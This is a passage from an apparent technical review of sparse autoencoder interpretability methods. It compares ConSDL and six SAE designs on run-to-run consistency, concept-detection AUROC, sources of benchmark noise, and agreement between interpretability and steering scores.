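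The artificial data also suits ConSDL because the features in it occur independently, while real concepts often occur together or imply each other. *SynthSAEBench* includes such correlations and hierarchies. On its data, SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed activations better without learning the true features, because they exploited noise from overlapping directions. Like matching pursuit, ConSDL uses a more flexible search than an ordinary encoder, and its near-perfect scores don't show that it would avoid this problem on data with correlated or hierarchical features.

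### Consistency on real activations

Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so Choi and colleagues compared three runs with one another. They trained ConSDL and six SAE designs on two image models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. ConSDL averaged 0.84 on DCS and 0.78 on MCC, while the six SAE designs averaged 0.71 on DCS and 0.57 on MCC.

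Much of ConSDL's advantage comes from the image models. On Pythia-160M, its MCC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the ReLU SAE, and another design had a slightly higher DCS. On GPT-2 Small, ConSDL led in MCC by more, 0.82 to 0.75. The team did not test models with billions of parameters, where the search would also add a lot of computation.

Greater consistency did not make the features better detectors. The team ran all the dictionaries on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. For Pythia-160M, the table shows each design's average MCC, together with its AUROC when the detector uses the best one or five features of the largest dictionary:

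| Method | MCC between runs | AUROC, one feature | AUROC, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ReLU | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TopK | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| iSAE | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The iSAE, a TopK variant that allows negative values, has the lowest consistency in the table, but it matches ConSDL at detecting concepts with one feature and does slightly better with five.

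### Why the scores are steadier than the features

The standard deviation of AUROC over three runs rounded to 0.00 for every method in the table. Individual features changed much more, but the average score could stay stable for several reasons.

The test chooses features separately in each run. If one run has a good feature for baseball at position 412 and another has a different one at position 9,070, the search finds the good feature in each. The score measures the best feature available in the dictionary, so it can stay the same across runs even if no particular feature recurs.

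Two different directions can also detect a concept equally well. Suppose the best possible direction has an AUROC of 0.95, and activations vary equally in all directions. Any direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the best one has an AUROC of 0.91, but the cosine between two such directions may be as low as 0.28, far below the threshold for a shared feature. When a detector combines several features, it can also get much the same information from runs that divide the same subspace differently. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest a further reason, since the features that contribute most tend to recur across runs.

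Averaging over 113 tasks also hides some variation between runs. If each task's score varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the average would be only 0.05/√113 ≈ 0.005, which would appear as 0.00 or 0.01 at two decimal places. A user who cares about one concept could therefore see noticeable differences between runs even when the benchmark average barely changes.

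The seed matters less for the supervised detectors. Difference in means is a formula, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so either method gives the same direction whenever it has the same activations and labels. Their results do vary with the choice of examples. Someone who retrains an SAE has to find the feature for each concept again and check that it still works.

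### How noisy the benchmarks are

Chanin examined how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from the SAE variant, the training seed, and the snapshot, meaning the point in training at which the test takes place. For detection with a single feature, the shares were:

| Source of variation | SAEBench probing tasks | The 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAE variant | 5% | 27% |
| Training seed | 71% | 8% |
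| Training snapshot | 24% | 65% |

On the SAEBench tasks, changing the seed affects the score much more than changing the variant, so a ranking based on one run of each variant would mostly reflect luck. If the two effects add independently, an experimenter would have to average about 14 runs per variant before the real differences between variants matched the remaining seed noise. On the 113 datasets, the real differences exceed the seed noise even with one run, which agrees with the small spread that Choi and colleagues found. The larger number of tasks may partly explain this.

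The percentages show where the variation comes from, not how large it is, so a seed can account for most of the variation even when the scores are nearly equal. But comparing SAE designs requires measuring small differences. *SynthSAEBench* argues that benchmarks based on real language models are too noisy to tell improved designs apart, and recommends adding tests on artificial data.

### When two benchmarks rank the same SAEs

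Even without noise, two benchmarks may disagree because they measure different things. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared an interpretability score with a steering score on 90 SAEs. The SAEs each had about 16,000 features and covered three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels.

The interpretability score measured how well automatic labels predicted which new passages would activate each feature, and the steering score followed AxBench's procedure. To compare the two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau, which without ties is

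τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between the two scores is 1 if they rank the SAEs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, which means the two scores put roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

The agreement depended on the SAE's sparsity. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 with about 520, though the negative result could easily be chance. Averaged over the six sparsity levels, tau was 0.17, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each steering score comes from only 100 concepts and a few instructions.

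Wang and colleagues tested whether features that can't steer at all were obscuring a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. They selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by 53% on average compared with the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering among the selected features was about zero.

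Neither of these scores measures detection, although the interpretability test comes close, since it checks whether a feature is active on text that matches its label. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues greatly improved detection by using labelled texts to choose SAE features, but steering got slightly worse. A good result on interpretability or steering is therefore weak evidence of good detection, and a researcher who wants a detector has to test detection directly.

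Rankings of SAE designs can change even between two detection tests. Matryoshka SAEs had the best single features at moderate sparsity in SAEBench, but they scored 0.01 below BatchTopK and ConSDL in Choi and colleagues' test on Pythia-160M. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant trend across eight designs. Differences of about 0.01 between SAE designs seldom repeat. AxBench found a larger difference, about 0.25, between supervised directions and SAE features chosen by their labels, and it appeared at all four sites.
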